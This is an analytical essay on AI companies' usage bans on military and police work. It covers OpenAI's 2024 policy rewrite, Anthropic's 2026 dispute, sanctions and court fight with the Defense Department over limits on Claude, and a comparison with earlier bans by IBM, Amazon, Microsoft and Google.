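OpenAI's usage policy had banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced this with a broader rule against using its service to harm people, which gave developing or using weapons as an example but omitted "military and warfare". OpenAI said the rewrite made the policy clearer, and did not mention allowing military customers.

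Two days later The Intercept reported the deletion. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, and that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect open-source software. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the old text had clearly ruled out military use, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law.

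OpenAI's explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, since a ban on all military use would also stop an army from using ChatGPT to fix a payroll program. But the company could have announced the change and its reason, and instead gave the reason only after a reporter asked.

OpenAI then moved closer to combat work in December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that defend against drones. The Washington Post reported that some employees objected internally. OpenAI said the partnership was purely defensive. Its Pentagon contract followed in 2025, and Biddle obtained a contract that reflects OpenAI's later deployment on classified military networks.

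### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic never banned military work. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024, and the company trained special versions for national security customers. By January 2026 its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this policy led to a dispute.

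In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up two of them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on its own. He also thought existing law didn't account for what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more of it than a user intended. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

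Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, insisted that no company could have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later assured the Department that the company had no objection. The government's concern is serious, because an army can't plan around a tool without knowing whether the supplier will object. The America First Policy Institute made a similar argument about operational uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026).

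But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits. It couldn't see how the Department used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. Anthropic could keep its own rule by refusing to sign, but if the Department had accepted the limits and then ignored them, the company might never have known.

### The sanctions

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions or declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as essential to national security and the second treats it as a danger.

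Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

The Department formalized the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Other parts of the government also kept talking to Anthropic. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

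More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It submitted this estimate to win its case, but the government didn't rebut it. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's annual value.

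In the earlier model, the harm an organisation suffers for keeping a rule is a given. Here the customer deliberately increased that harm. Anthropic knew about the threats when it refused, although Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors went further than the label's legal effect. This is the clearest case so far of an organisation keeping its own rule when doing so would hurt it.

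Anthropic may also have gained from its stand. The government's lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen since the sanctions, and the stand probably appealed to staff and some customers. In the same month, the company removed the general promise to pause from its safety framework, so its firmness in this dispute is weak evidence of how it treats its other rules.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the sanctions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no legal basis for the designation or the wider boycott. The Department could still choose another supplier.

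The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the same limits had been in place for two years while the Department praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. If she is right, a company that refused privately might have lost only the contract. That gives companies a reason to disclose less about their rules, and outsiders can't check rules they don't know about.

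In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company could be enough to justify the designation, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

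Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the government on 25 September, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors uncertain.

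On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

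Anthropic has won a ruling against the broad sanctions, but for now it remains under the designation that the Washington court upheld. Whatever the courts decide, it has probably lost much of its military business. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

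Congress may remove the government's strongest means of pressure in such disputes. By the end of July, a defence bill contained language that would stop the Pentagon from calling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Money, wording, staff and punishment

| Ban | Money at stake | Wording | Staff pressure | Who could punish the company |
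| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, police | Little | Vague: "general purpose" | Little in public | Campaigners, if it resumed sales |
| Amazon, police | Little | Precise in its service terms | Some staff had opposed the sales since 2018 | Campaigners and investors, if it resumed sales |
| Microsoft, police | None from US police in 2020 | Precise but narrow | More than 250 staff wanted it to stop working with police | Campaigners, if it dropped the ban |
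| Google, weapons | Potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Depended on a technology's main purpose | Very strong in 2018, weaker by 2025 | Its own staff, if it dropped the ban |
| OpenAI, military | Up to $200 million from one later contract | Broad and clear | Little in public before the change | Almost nobody |
| Anthropic, two military uses | Billions of dollars, by its own estimate | Narrow, with some terms open to dispute | Strong support from staff at rival companies | The government, for keeping the limits |

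Anthropic's limits were the most expensive to keep, and the company has kept them. But their hardest test began less than a year ago, and Google kept its weapons pledge for much longer than that before dropping it, so it is too early to say that Anthropic's limits will last.

Clear wording could make a ban easier to enforce but harder for a company to keep. A Pentagon contract clearly conflicted with OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare", so the company had to change the text before it could openly do such work. IBM, whose letter was vaguer, signed its Home Office contract without changing the letter. A vague ban may therefore remain in place longer while preventing less.

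Staff influence faded at Google. In 2018 the company needed the engineers who threatened to leave, and it abandoned Project Maven. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Workers who see colleagues lose their jobs for protesting are less likely to challenge the company when it drops a promise. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the government, even though OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic.

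The federal government can penalize a supplier in ways an ordinary customer can't. A police department that couldn't buy Rekognition went to another company. In June 2020 President Trump shared a post calling for the government to bar Microsoft from federal contracts because of its police ban, but no such penalty followed. The government did carry out a similar threat against Anthropic. A company that limits military use now has to consider that it could lose other customers as well as the military contract.

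### Why reversals dominate the news

All six of these cases are well known because journalists covered them, and journalists are more likely to cover a company that drops a famous promise than one that keeps an obscure one. If 50 companies banned a use of their technology and 10 later dropped the ban, reporters might write about 8 of those reversals and only 2 of the 40 bans that survived. Readers of those 10 stories might conclude that companies break 80% of such promises, when the true figure is 20%.

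The press also misses some failures. OpenAI's deletion became public within two days because a reporter was watching a famous company's policy page. A small supplier of surveillance software could make the same edit without anyone noticing, or keep its ban and sell through a reseller. Press coverage can therefore understate the failure rate as well as overstate it, so it isn't a reliable measure. A better study would take every ban that companies had published by a certain date, such as the end of 2020, and compare each with the company's current terms and contracts.
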